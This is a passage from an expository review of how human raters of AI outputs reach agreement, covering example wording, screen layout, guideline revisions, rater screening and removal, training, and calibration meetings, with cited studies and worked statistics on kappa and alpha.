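People may also pick up features of an example that its writer didn't mean to teach. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looked for this in 14 datasets used to test language models. On average, about 73 percent of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 60 percent of the collected items. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example began with "how long", as did 88 percent of the test questions.

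A test of whether the examples caused the dominant pattern had ten graduate students in language technology write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. With examples, the share of questions that followed the pattern rose from 38 to 68 percent in one task and from 8 to 32 percent in the other.

The annotators in all of this work wrote new items rather than judging existing ones, so the findings apply to raters only by analogy. A rater can't copy an example's wording into a score, but could compare answers to the example on the wrong feature. In Ariel and Laban's worked example about retirement savings, comfort takes up about 40 percent of the reply. Some raters might look for that percentage when they should be asking whether the rest of the answer is useful.

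Pradhan's results give some support to this worry. Adding a picture to a concept label lowered accuracy in four of the six tasks, perhaps because a single picture represents a concept poorly. The differences were at most four percentage points, and the picture helped in the other two tasks. Still, it seems sensible to state each rule and illustrate it with several examples that have little else in common.

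### The screen as part of the instructions

Raters also respond to how the task appears on their screens. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people in the US label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read a tutorial with definitions and examples and could reopen the definitions at any time. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

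Raters marked 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech when the questions about hate speech and offensive language appeared on one screen, and 33.5 percent when they went through all their tweets for hate speech first and then again for offensive language. The share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6 percent on the single screen to 59.0 percent in another layout. Kern and colleagues suspect the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it needs the fewest clicks.

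An auditor who switched between these two layouts could report a 25 percent increase in hate speech even though the texts and written rules had not changed. Agreement within the team might not reveal the problem, since everyone would be using the same layout. It is also unclear which layout gives better labels, because Kern and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the labels with, and they consider such answers hard to define for hate speech. An auditor can keep the layout constant when comparing AI models and publish it with the guidelines.

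### Revisions that change the question

When agreement is low, organizers usually revise the guidelines and try again. Revision can clarify what raters were meant to measure or replace that with something easier to agree on. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) describe their revisions in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* in enough detail for readers to see some of both.

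An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Someone who refuses a COVID vaccine "because one day I want to have babies" is relying on the unstated premise that vaccines cause infertility. Pastor and Oostdijk wanted to find such arguments in tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. Three students labeled four sets of 36 to 40 tweets, working separately on each set and then meeting to discuss it.

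Agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was practically at chance for the first set (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.018). From the second set on, the students had to write out each argument's premises and conclusion, and agreement improved. It rose more sharply in the third set, to an alpha of 0.454, after Pastor and Oostdijk narrowed the scope. The earlier guidelines had only loosely required the unstated part to concern immigration or COVID-19. The new version listed subtopics, with examples of the controversial claims that qualified.

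Writing out the argument makes raters do the original task more carefully, whereas the scope rule changes which tweets count. Under the final guidelines, a tweet whose missing premise is neutral gets the label "none", even if that premise would complete the argument. The labels therefore record unstated political stances on two topics, which is narrower than the usual meaning of "enthymeme". Pastor and Oostdijk say this openly, and they had good reasons for the restriction because they were interested in manipulation. A reader who saw only the improvement in alpha might think the students had become better at recognizing enthymemes in general.

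Between sets, the students also practiced, discussed their labels and moved on to different tweets, so the scope rule may not account for all of the rise in alpha to 0.454. In the fourth set, alpha fell back to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the drop to streaks of poor work by one student, although that student's labels in the set agreed well with another student's (kappa 0.746).

The main labeling also shows how much agreement can depend on the raters once the guidelines are fixed. Five annotators worked in different combinations on batches of about 185 tweets, now with three possible labels. One team of three reached an alpha of 0.69 and 0.75 on its two batches, while another reached only 0.28 and 0.22. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute the difference to who was on the team. Team membership can't be the whole explanation, because another team's alpha ranged from 0.32 to 0.54 across three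 batches, but the gap between teams suggests that agreement doesn't depend on the guidelines alone.

### Naming the guideline that applies

Two raters may fail the same answer for different reasons. One might think it omits a necessary warning, and the other that it is condescending. They count as agreeing, but will probably disagree about an answer with only one of these faults. A label alone also doesn't show whether a rater consulted the guidelines.

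In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose guideline-centered annotation, in which raters record which guidelines apply to a text and never see the labels. Each guideline describes a feature of the text, and the organizers use a fixed table to convert the chosen guidelines into labels. If raters could see the labels, they might decide on one and then look for a guideline to justify it.

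The researchers tried the method on 200 sentences from news articles, with 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. One pair of annotators assigned labels in the ordinary way, and another pair named guidelines. The pair that named guidelines agreed somewhat less on the resulting labels, with an alpha of 0.46 against 0.54 in the first batch of 100 sentences and 0.58 against 0.62 in the second. They agreed even less on the guidelines themselves, at 0.29 and 0.39.

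The guideline pair made different choices on 115 sentences. For 66 of them (57 percent), the choices led to the same label, so ordinary labeling would have counted them as agreement. The pair that assigned labels directly said they looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and relied more on their own criteria as the study went on. They may still have been applying the guidelines from memory, but there is no way to tell from their labels.

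This transparency takes raters more time. Naming guidelines took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 for ordinary labels. Only two people used each method, so the small differences in agreement mean little. Hiding the labels would also be difficult for many AI standards, because a rater who selects "reveals private information" knows that the answer fails. An auditor could instead ask raters to name the guideline for a sample of answers and include an option for cases that no guideline covers. Frequent use of that option would show where raters were relying on their own judgment, and where ambiguous rules might be causing their disagreements. If the guidelines wrongly exempted some violations, the recorded choices would help the auditor estimate how many answers had passed because of the exemption.

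## Screening, training and removing raters

Once the guidelines are fixed, organizers can still raise agreement by training raters, which changes how they judge. They can also change who the raters are by testing applicants and dropping people whose labels don't fit. Many projects do both and then publish a single agreement figure.

Changing the team can raise agreement without changing anyone's judgment. Suppose ten raters label 100 answers that all depend on one disputed rule. Seven think the rule allows the answers and three think it forbids them. Two raters picked at random agree 53 percent of the time, since 24 of the 45 possible pairs read the rule the same way. If the organizers drop the three, agreement rises to 100 percent, whether those three were careless or were the only ones who understood the rule.

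### Agreement with and without training

Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, used a meta-analysis to estimate the effect of training on agreement. They combined 346 agreement figures from 96 studies in which people labeled the meanings of ambiguous words, the melody and stress of speech (prosody), or individual speech sounds. On average, trained raters agreed 81 percent of the time and untrained raters 70 percent.

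The amount of training also mattered. Bayerl and Paul counted two days or more of training as high intensity and a day or less as low. When a study didn't give the length, they relied on descriptions such as "well-trained annotators".

| Average raw agreement | High-intensity training | Low-intensity training | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 86% | 75% | 70% |
| Speech sounds | 78% | 67% | 26% |
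| Prosody | 93% | 83% | 83% |

For word meanings, they found no significant difference, probably because few of those studies reported how much training they gave.

The projects compared differed in much besides training. Some studies set out to find the limits of agreement and often used untrained raters, so the untrained average may be lower for reasons other than the lack of training. The mix of tasks differed too, with word meanings supplying 19 of the 32 untrained figures but only one of the 28 for high-intensity training. That alone shouldn't account for the gap, because each group's mix of tasks would predict about 80 percent agreement, based on the average for each task. The 26 percent for untrained raters of speech sounds is much less reliable, since it rests on only three figures.

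Bayerl and Paul also had to use raw percentages, because too few studies reported kappa. Labeling speech sounds is very different from judging whether a chatbot's answer is condescending. An AI project can probably expect training to raise agreement, and more training to raise it further, but the 11-point gap is a poor guide to the size of the increase.

Agreement was lower in studies with more raters. The standardized coefficient is −0.28 in Bayerl and Paul's table of results and −0.09 in their text, so the relationship is negative either way. The number of figures in each subgroup fits the text, so they may have swapped two rows of the table. They suggest that a small team may not include the full range of possible disagreements, which is a reason to be cautious about high agreement between only two people.

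On prosody, teams made up only of experts or only of novices both averaged 87 percent agreement, while teams that mixed the two averaged 78 percent. Bayerl and Paul don't assume that the novices were wrong when they disagreed with the experts, since some of their labels may have reflected another valid view of the language. Across all three tasks the gap was smaller, 81 against 78 percent, and not statistically significant. Still, an organizer who hires only one kind of person may get higher agreement by leaving out people who would have disagreed.

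### Stopping once agreement is high enough

Reported agreement also varied with the reason for measuring it. Agreement averaged 86 percent in studies that needed labels to build or test automatic systems, and 74 percent in studies of reliability itself. Researchers generally consider agreement below 80 percent too low for training a system, so they keep working until they pass that level, or don't publish. Bayerl and Paul conclude that a published figure often reflects what a research community considers good enough.

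Many teams now set such a level in advance. *What About Emotions?* (2025), a project on labeling emotions in app reviews, required every pair of raters to reach a kappa of at least 0.60 in every round. After each round, the team discussed the main disagreements.

A target kappa is a sensible way to stop a team from using labels that are mostly noise, but stopping as soon as the team reaches it inflates the final figure. Suppose two raters would match on 80 percent of answers in the long run, and on 50 percent by chance, so their true kappa is 0.60. They label 100 new answers in each round and stop when kappa reaches 0.70, which takes 85 matches. Luck alone produces at least 85 matches in about 13 percent of rounds. Even if their discussions between rounds don't improve their agreement, they have an even chance of reaching the target within five rounds. When they do, the kappa they report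 will average about 0.73.

Labeling a fresh batch after the final round would bring the figure back to about 0.60. Publishing every round would also help by showing readers how many attempts the team needed. Bayerl and Paul ask researchers to state whether they aimed for a threshold or for the highest agreement they could get.

A team that keeps missing an agreement target of 0.70 has a reason to adopt whichever interpretation gets its raters to agree soonest, even if another fits the standard better.

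### Whether training makes raters more accurate

Psychologists who study ratings of job performance have tried to measure raters' accuracy directly. In a typical experiment, people watch a video of a manager talking to an employee and score the manager on qualities such as leadership and sensitivity. The researchers then compare these scores with what they call true scores.

The method with the best record is frame-of-reference training, which closely resembles what many AI raters go through. The trainer explains each quality and describes weak and strong examples of it. Trainees score a practice video of a manager and discuss their scores, and the trainer then tells them what scores the manager should have received and why. In a meta-analysis, *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) concluded that this training improves accuracy. The size of the improvement varied by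 measure, and it was among the largest on one that captures, roughly, whether raters put people in the right order on each quality.

Roch and colleagues updated Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, which also covered rater error training. This training teaches raters to avoid habits such as leniency (scoring everyone too high) and halo (letting one good impression raise every score). It seems to work less well than teaching raters a standard. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamovlis, 1990) summarizes earlier findings that error training gave raters new biases and improved accuracy less than frame-of-reference training did. A rater who has learned to distrust high scores may lower some that were deserved. AI raters could do the same if their trainers warn them that they pass too many answers.

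Some of the evidence for frame-of-reference training may be too favorable. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) object in *Rater training* that past studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made an improvement easy to show. They report that repeated practice at rating still improved accuracy compared with a more demanding control group. This supports the earlier point that people may need practice even when the written rules are complete.

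It is less clear how long the benefits last. *Frame of reference rater training issues* reports better accuracy even when raters did the task two weeks after training. But Bayerl and Paul cite research on rating language proficiency, a task similar to essay scoring, in which the effects of training may not have lasted long. They also cite a study of nasal speech ratings in which experienced listeners, trained or not, were more reliable than inexperienced listeners who had been trained. They therefore recommend measuring agreement repeatedly and retraining raters at regular intervals. Agreement measured in the first week of a six-month project is weak evidence about the reliability of labels produced in the last week.

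Training might also make a rater more consistent without bringing their scores closer to anyone else's. An examiner who always scores essays one point lower than a colleague is consistent, yet the two never give the same score. Giving each rater some items twice would show whether training had made individuals more consistent, which agreement between raters can't show by itself.

The largest reservation is that accuracy here, as with gold labels, means closeness to experts' judgment. The true scores usually come from experts who rate the videos separately and then agree on a final score. According to *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, the ultimate goal of the training is for raters to share one conception of performance. After training, raters' conceptions were closer to a reference version, and those whose conceptions were closer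 to it also rated more accurately.

That result fits both explanations for a rise in agreement. If the experts share a prejudice, say in favor of managers who talk confidently, raters who learn it will also get higher accuracy scores. But the experts are probably right more often than untrained students, so some of the gain is likely real.

### Screening raters by agreement

Before training starts, screening can favor raters who share the organizers' interpretation of the task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI language models on people's choices between texts, such as the best of four summaries of an online post. The labeling company Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. It then mixed items on which several of them agreed into its freelancers' work. Freelancers who did badly on these items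 lost their place in the project.

A benchmark made this way leaves out every item the trusted labelers disagreed on, so it can't test how freelancers handle the hardest cases. It also penalizes a freelancer who notices something that all the trusted labelers missed.

Ziegler and colleagues later checked the labels on two tasks: choosing the most positive story continuation and choosing the best summary. Two people picking at random would agree 25 percent of the time.

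| How often two people made the same choice | Positive continuation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| A labeler and a researcher | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

On summaries, the labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers, as one would expect if they had settled on their own interpretation. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparisons with researchers cover only 100 items per task and the pattern reverses for story continuations. The paper's main text also gives the agreement between researchers and labelers as 38 and 46 percent, which contradicts the table.

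Labelers' preference for copied text also suggests that they shared a habit. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the original text, and labelers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate. If the trusted labelers did this too, other labelers who did it would have scored better on the benchmark.

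OpenAI compared labelers with researchers more directly when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and how researchers compared the results with their own labels. The researchers aimed for at least 75 percent agreement on both tasks but treated this as a soft cutoff. That target was demanding, since researchers in related work on summaries by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. Applicants also had to write good responses to sensitive prompts and say which topics and cultural groups they could judge.

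The labelers who passed the screening test agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The gap is larger than the margins of error of about 1.5 points. It is the opposite of what one would expect if choosing people who agree with the researchers also produced a like-minded team.

This comparison is only suggestive, because Ouyang and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. The groups may have rated different answers, some of which were easier to tell apart. They may also have worked under different priorities. Labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, which the unscreened group never did, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The screening was also partly meant to find people who could together recognize sensitive content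 in many areas, which might well have made the team more varied.

The unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones, so screening probably didn't decide the main result. This is weaker evidence about finer judgments, such as whether a particular answer is harmful, where the researchers' own views could matter more.

Developers disclose little about how they choose raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' publications, reports that Meta tested candidate annotators for Llama 2 on their reading, writing and "alignment with our sensitive topics guidelines". These tests applied to the people who wrote example answers, but it is unclear whether they also applied to those who compared answers. The survey found no information about annotator selection in Meta's follow-up work.

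Academic projects sometimes screen for agreement on values as well. For *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark on physical social norms, 350 people took a qualification task and a third passed. The task checked, among other things, whether they could identify the best action in a situation. Some who failed had presumably misread the instructions, but others may have had a different view of what people ought to do. The raters who remain will tend to share the researchers' view, so their agreement is weak evidence that most people would agree.

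Recruitment platforms do some of the screening. *SpecEval* (2025), which checks models against their developers' published behavior specifications, and *ProactBench* (2026) both hired "AI taskers" through Prolific, which markets these workers as experienced in labeling data for AI. *ProactBench* also required a degree, at least 100 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. People with such records are probably more careful than average, but they have also spent a long time learning what clients accept.

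A short screening test can weed out people who don't understand the task, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest will agree on difficult items. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers kept six of eight applicants after a 50-item test on hate speech in German TikTok content. The six reached an alpha of 0.49 in a pilot, and agreement was 0.43 in the main round. Two raters agreed more than 90 percent of the time on clear-cut topics, but only 56 to 69 percent of the time on contested ones.

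### Removing raters and their labels

Organizers can also remove raters, or individual labels, after seeing how well the ratings agree. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually well-documented case at the chip company NVIDIA. About 1,000 people scored AI answers on five qualities, and kappa for helpfulness was at first only 0.465.

The team then clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. If three raters differed by more than two points on helpfulness, the team collected two more scores and kept the three that agreed best. Its contractor reviewed the work and removed annotators it did not trust and those who consistently disagreed with others. Kappa rose to 0.706. Finally, the team dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, and kappa reached 0.791. Altogether, it discarded about half of the annotations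 it had collected.

Some of that rise probably came from better judgment, since clearer guidelines would have helped. But keeping the three closest scores out of five raises agreement even among people who are guessing. If there were only two labels, at least three of any five people would have to give the same one, so the three kept scores would always agree. The effect is smaller on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, and only about a fifth of the samples had five scores. Dropping the disputed samples also has to raise agreement, because it removes disagreements from the calculation. Wang and colleagues don't report how much each step contributed.

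The researchers had a good reason to filter their labels. Their early tests suggested that noisy labels would hurt the reward model they were building, a program that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. They didn't remove every disagreement, because they recognized that some came from personal preference rather than misunderstanding. Their final kappa describes only the labels they kept, so it doesn't show how often two of their raters would agree on a new answer, which someone auditing an AI system would want to know.

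The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset. The paper credits strict recruitment, the removal of underperforming annotators, and the filtering of outlying labels and samples with high disagreement. These steps change who rates and which labels count. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) likewise ignored people with low kappa or too many failed test questions. It also left them out of the average kappa it reported, so that average is high partly because people were excluded for disagreeing.

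Removing poor raters is still necessary because some people click through tasks without reading them, but they are hard to tell from honest dissenters. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers by other means. In one, 123 people had rated the same 350 items for AI safety, and 19 of them were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of whom were spammers. One filter removed the people who agreed least with everyone else, as measured by average kappa.

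The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. They did best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent, and on the survey they never classified people more accurately than keeping everyone would have. With every filter, removing more than about 5 percent moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters.

This happened because most spammers gave labels that looked much like anyone else's, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat a single answer. When most items are safe, someone who always clicks "safe" usually agrees with the majority. A careful rater who notices unusual dangers agrees less often and looks worse. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a related mistake. When a minority group of raters consistently sees items differently, standard statistical models of rater quality can lead an organizer to conclude that these raters do poor work,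 even though it is as good as anyone's.

Both findings concern tasks in which people may legitimately differ. An auditor applying a company's fixed policy has more reason to remove a rater who keeps departing from it. Even then, low agreement alone doesn't show who has misread the policy. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), organizers commonly monitor raters by comparing their labels with an expert's. If the organizer uses only these comparisons, the best test of a rater's quality is a simple cutoff on average agreement. But if the expert has misread the policy, the cutoff will remove the raters who read it correctly.

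Organizers can avoid much of this problem by judging raters on something other than agreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which built a dataset of opinions on AI-generated images, looked for failed attention checks, very short working times, few comments and inconsistent answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed people who failed attention checks at least twice, copied and pasted their reasons, or seemed to have used AI tools to write them. A rater with an unpopular view can pass all of these tests, as long as the attention checks have uncontroversial answers.

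If a project does use agreement to screen raters, a low cutoff chosen in advance does less harm. *ProactBench* set its threshold at the level of chance before collecting any data, so the researchers could not raise it later to improve their figures. Sometimes removing a rater makes almost no difference to the results. In *VEATIC* (2023), a study of emotions in videos, one rater's scores barely correlated with the consensus. The consensus scores with and without this rater had a correlation of 0.999, and the researchers kept the rater to preserve a different reading of the videos.

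## Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, raters discuss their differences, which can change how they judge, whereas removing a rater who disagrees leaves the other raters' judgment unchanged. Raters usually agree more often when they label again after the meeting.

The value of the extra agreement depends on how the raters settled their differences. In the earlier worked example, each rater misjudges 15 percent of answers before training. Two such raters disagree on 25.5 percent of answers and make the same mistake on another 2.25 percent. If they discuss every disagreement and settle on one label each time, agreement reaches 100 percent. If they always settle on the right label, both end up right on 97.75 percent of answers. If the junior rater always gives way to the senior one, both end up right on 85 percent, which is no better than before.

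Neither outcome corrects the 2.25 percent, because meetings normally cover only the items that raters disagreed on. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, for instance, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had experts rate people's teamwork and creativity in conversations with AI teammates. They refined their rubrics where agreement was low or the experts found the wording ambiguous. A mistake that every rater makes doesn't lower agreement, and raters who share a misreading will rarely report that the wording is unclear.

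### From the first labels to the second

Suppose a standard forbids a chatbot to discourage people from seeking medical care. A user mentions falling off a ladder yesterday and later asks about a headache. The chatbot replies that most headaches come from tension and recommends rest. One rater passes the reply and another fails it.

Both have labeled it alone, knowing that they will have to explain their labels to colleagues. That may make them read more carefully or choose whichever label is easier to defend. At the meeting they disclose their labels. A rater in the minority has a good reason to reread the conversation and may now notice the fall. Being outnumbered is also a reason to give in, even though the vote count adds no information about the reply. If the trainer speaks first, everyone else can adjust their answers. Collecting labels and written reasons before anyone speaks prevents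 this.

The discussion may show that the rater who passed the reply overlooked the fall, or thought the rule covers only explicit advice against seeing a doctor, when the guidelines also mention false reassurance. A colleague of any rank can settle either point by finding the passage. But if the guidelines don't specify whether a reply discourages care by failing to mention it, no passage can settle the disagreement. Confidence and seniority then count for more, as does the wish to finish when thirty items remain.

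Someone then has to make a ruling. If the trainer speaks for the author of the standard, raters have a reason to accept the ruling even if they would have decided otherwise. A ruling from the most experienced rater may rest only on that person's experience. Afterwards the team can add a rule to the guidelines, or the raters can remember the decision. They then label independently again, using either the same items or new ones.

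### Experiments on discussion and influence

Researchers have tested discussion and social influence on questions with known answers, so they could measure accuracy as well as agreement. In *Cicero* (2019), Chen, Bragg and colleagues had online workers with different answers argue in real time. The average worker's accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points on a task of identifying relationships stated in a text, and from 66.7 to 98.8 percent on a task based on the word game Codenames.

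Seeing other people's answers without their reasons brought estimates closer together but made the group as a whole no more accurate in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, a 2011 experiment by Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues. They asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates over five rounds. Some participants saw the average of the others' estimates or the full list, while a control group saw neither. Those who saw others' estimates nevertheless grew more confident. An organizer who looked only at the spread of the estimates, or at how sure people said they were, would have thought the exercise had worked.

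In a much larger experiment, discussion improved accuracy. For *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018), Navajas and colleagues asked a live audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups talked separately, so a persuasive but mistaken person could mislead only four others.

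Whether people exchange reasons or only answers seems to matter, although these experiments also differed in their tasks. People do both in a calibration meeting. The favorable results probably carry over to missed facts and misread rules, where a rater with a good argument can point to something in the text. They are much weaker evidence about questions the standard leaves open, such as whether silence about medical care counts as discouragement. Unlike the height of the Eiffel Tower, the answer to that question may depend on the ruling.

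### Discussed summaries and a narrower rule

The teams that held meetings about AI outputs generally had no outside answer key and measured only agreement. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired labelers to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and made some of the same choices themselves. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries by the same model, and about 80 percent of the easiest, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed.

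The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose which comparisons to discuss or how often they had agreed on those at first, so these figures don't measure how much discussion raised agreement. But guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, and Stiennon and colleagues describe the comparisons as quite difficult and subjective. Colleagues who talk can evidently agree nearly all the time, even on questions that are partly a matter of taste. Voting combines several raters' judgments without asking anyone to change their mind. Taking the most common choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent.

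In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) measured agreement between two annotators before and after a single meeting. Im and a product manager at the same company, who had not helped design the study, judged 120 conversations in which an AI agent handled an airline or retail customer's request. They agreed least on whether the agent had complied with company policy. At the meeting, which followed a procedure fixed in advance, they decided to judge compliance by how things stood at the end of the conversation, so an agent that made a mistake and then corrected it would now pass. Both then independently judged compliance again in all 120 conversations.

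| Policy compliance, 120 conversations | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 65.0% | 74.2% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 49% | 63% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.317 | 0.306 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.315 | 0.595 |

The second row follows from the raw agreement and kappa. Under the new rule both annotators passed more conversations, so the agreement expected by chance rose by about 14 points, while raw agreement rose by only 9. The meeting seems to have improved agreement as measured by raw agreement and AC1, but not as measured by kappa.

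Im's figures also let us calculate how often the annotators agreed on violations. Before the meeting, they agreed that at least 30 conversations broke the policy and disagreed about 42. After it, they agreed on 13 violations, and only one annotator saw a violation in another 31 conversations. Their agreement would therefore have been less useful for finding violations after the meeting.

The new rule is defensible, because a customer may not care about a mistake that the agent corrected. It also narrows the question. If an agent promises a refund that the policy forbids and then retracts it, the conversation now counts as compliant, though a company worried about broken promises would want to know about it.

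Im handled the meeting well in other respects. The annotators met only once. Repeating the meeting until agreement reached a target would have inflated the final figure. Im also kept and released the original labels, so readers can see which labels changed and can use the originals if they prefer the broader question.

### The same items or new ones

The largest rise in agreement came from *SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing whether AI models can evaluate science teaching materials. Two education researchers scored 29 published school lessons against 13 criteria, drawing on official reviews of the units the lessons came from. They agreed on 60.6 percent of scores, with a kappa of 0.227. A senior researcher then led two meetings where they discussed their disagreements, clarified the boundaries between scores, and worked out shared decision rules. The two then independently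 rescored the same 29 lessons and agreed on 89.7 percent of scores, with a kappa of 0.724.

Unlike in Im's study, kappa rose steeply along with raw agreement, so a shift toward one common label can't explain the gain. Memory might explain part of it, because the coders had already revised their first scores to fit the new rules before they scored the lessons again. A coder who remembered the ruling on a lesson could repeat it without being able to apply the rule to other lessons.

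New items are a better test. To check whether agreement was holding up, Li and colleagues had both researchers score the same 24 lessons while coding the rest of the dataset. They agreed on 95 percent of the scores, with a kappa of 0.858. The rules evidently worked on lessons other than the ones they came from, although the coders had also had much more practice by then. The coders were partly transferring scores from existing reviews to single lessons, which may be easier to standardize than judging a chatbot's answer afresh.

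Using new items rules out the possibility that the coders agreed only because they remembered particular rulings, but it doesn't test whether those rulings were right. The coders could have applied a senior researcher's misreading as consistently as a correct reading.

In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two annotators read conversations between distressed people and supporters, and sorted each message from the distressed person into one of nine categories, mostly types of psychological defense. They trained on four batches of ten new conversations, and met after each batch to review disagreements and update the codebook. Kappa was 0.496 on the first batch and fell to 0.426 on the second, after the team had introduced a simplified procedure. It then rose to 0.642 and 0.667 on the third and fourth. On the 2,336 messages of the final dataset,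 it was 0.639.

So the gain from training largely held, and a team that had met only once would have seen agreement fall. In the final round, however, the annotators also saw suggestions from an AI system that the team had built and refined with their feedback. Each labeled without seeing the other's choices, but the suggestions could have pulled both toward the same label. Without the suggestions, agreement might have dropped further.

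None of these projects had a comparison group that labeled twice without meeting. Even without a meeting, raters may catch their own mistakes when they see an item again, and they get practice from labeling several batches. An organizer could measure how much the meeting itself contributes by having half the raters relabel before they discuss anything.

### Written rulings and unwritten understandings

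A ruling is easiest to examine if the team records the new rule and the case that prompted it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test of three AI models. Two outside coders scored 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 on whether the model clarified vague requests, let the user steer its work, and helped the user check the answer. They then discussed borderline cases on a call, tightened the descriptions of the scores, and scored all 180 transcripts again without knowing which instructions the model had received.

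One model said it would work through a legal question in three steps, then went straight ahead. The first coder gave it 2, the score for proposing a plan and having the user confirm it. The second gave it 1. On the call, they agreed that confirmation requires a pause for the user's reply, and they changed the score to 1. This looks like better judgment, because the user had not confirmed the plan.

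Another ruling is more doubtful. Before answering a technical question, a model asked whether the user was working in Python or another language. One coder gave it 1 for clarification and the other gave it 0, and they settled on 0 because the model had asked only one follow-up question. Yet the published scale, which Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote for judging benchmarks and reused here, assigns 1 when clarification is incidental. A new coder who had only the scale might well choose 1. Readers can spot the problem because the paper describes the case.

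After the call, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across the models and scales where it could be calculated. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't report agreement before the call, so the effect of the tightened descriptions is unknown.

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) left much less of a record. Three contractors scored recordings of a customer-support voice agent from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They first scored five recordings alone, then met with a moderator to go through their disagreements. Where the rubric was ambiguous, they agreed on an interpretation, but they kept only informal notes of these agreements and didn't change the rubric's descriptions of the scores.

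On the 209 recordings that followed, Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.15 and 0.08 for every quality, about what chance would produce. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to scores bunched near the top of the scale, where alpha can be low even when raters hardly differ. That explanation seems right for the agent's handling of accents, where the average score was 4.88 and all three raters' scores were within a point of each other on 88.5 percent of recordings.

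It doesn't work for the clarity of the agent's speech. The three raters were within a point of each other on only 50.7 percent of recordings, and their average scores ranged from 3.74 to 4.85. Sayyad and colleagues point out that 90.9 percent of those ratings were within a point, but that figure compares an AI judge with the raters' average. The raters may have left the meeting with different ideas of what they had agreed, or begun scoring differently later. A written rule would have given them something to check and made it easier to tell which had happened.

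Unwritten understandings can also raise agreement, as Hak and Bernts found in their transcript of a training session. Stiennon and colleagues openly relied on such understandings. Their instructions list six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and state that there are no hard rules for trading one off against another. Labelers would "pick up" the trade-offs "through practice and feedback". To help them, the researchers ran a shared chat room, held office hours, and occasionally called labelers to talk about disagreements. Another team given the same instructions would have had to work out its own trade-offs.

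### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Some disagreements survive calibration. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight scales, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the reply set out the AI's limits. The paper calls the rubric "calibrated", referring to one 90-minute session, or about 11 minutes per scale. In that session, the psychiatrists reviewed all of the scales, discussed what the scores meant, rated practice examples and talked about their differences. Jafari and colleagues describe no check on whether the psychiatrists agreed by the end.

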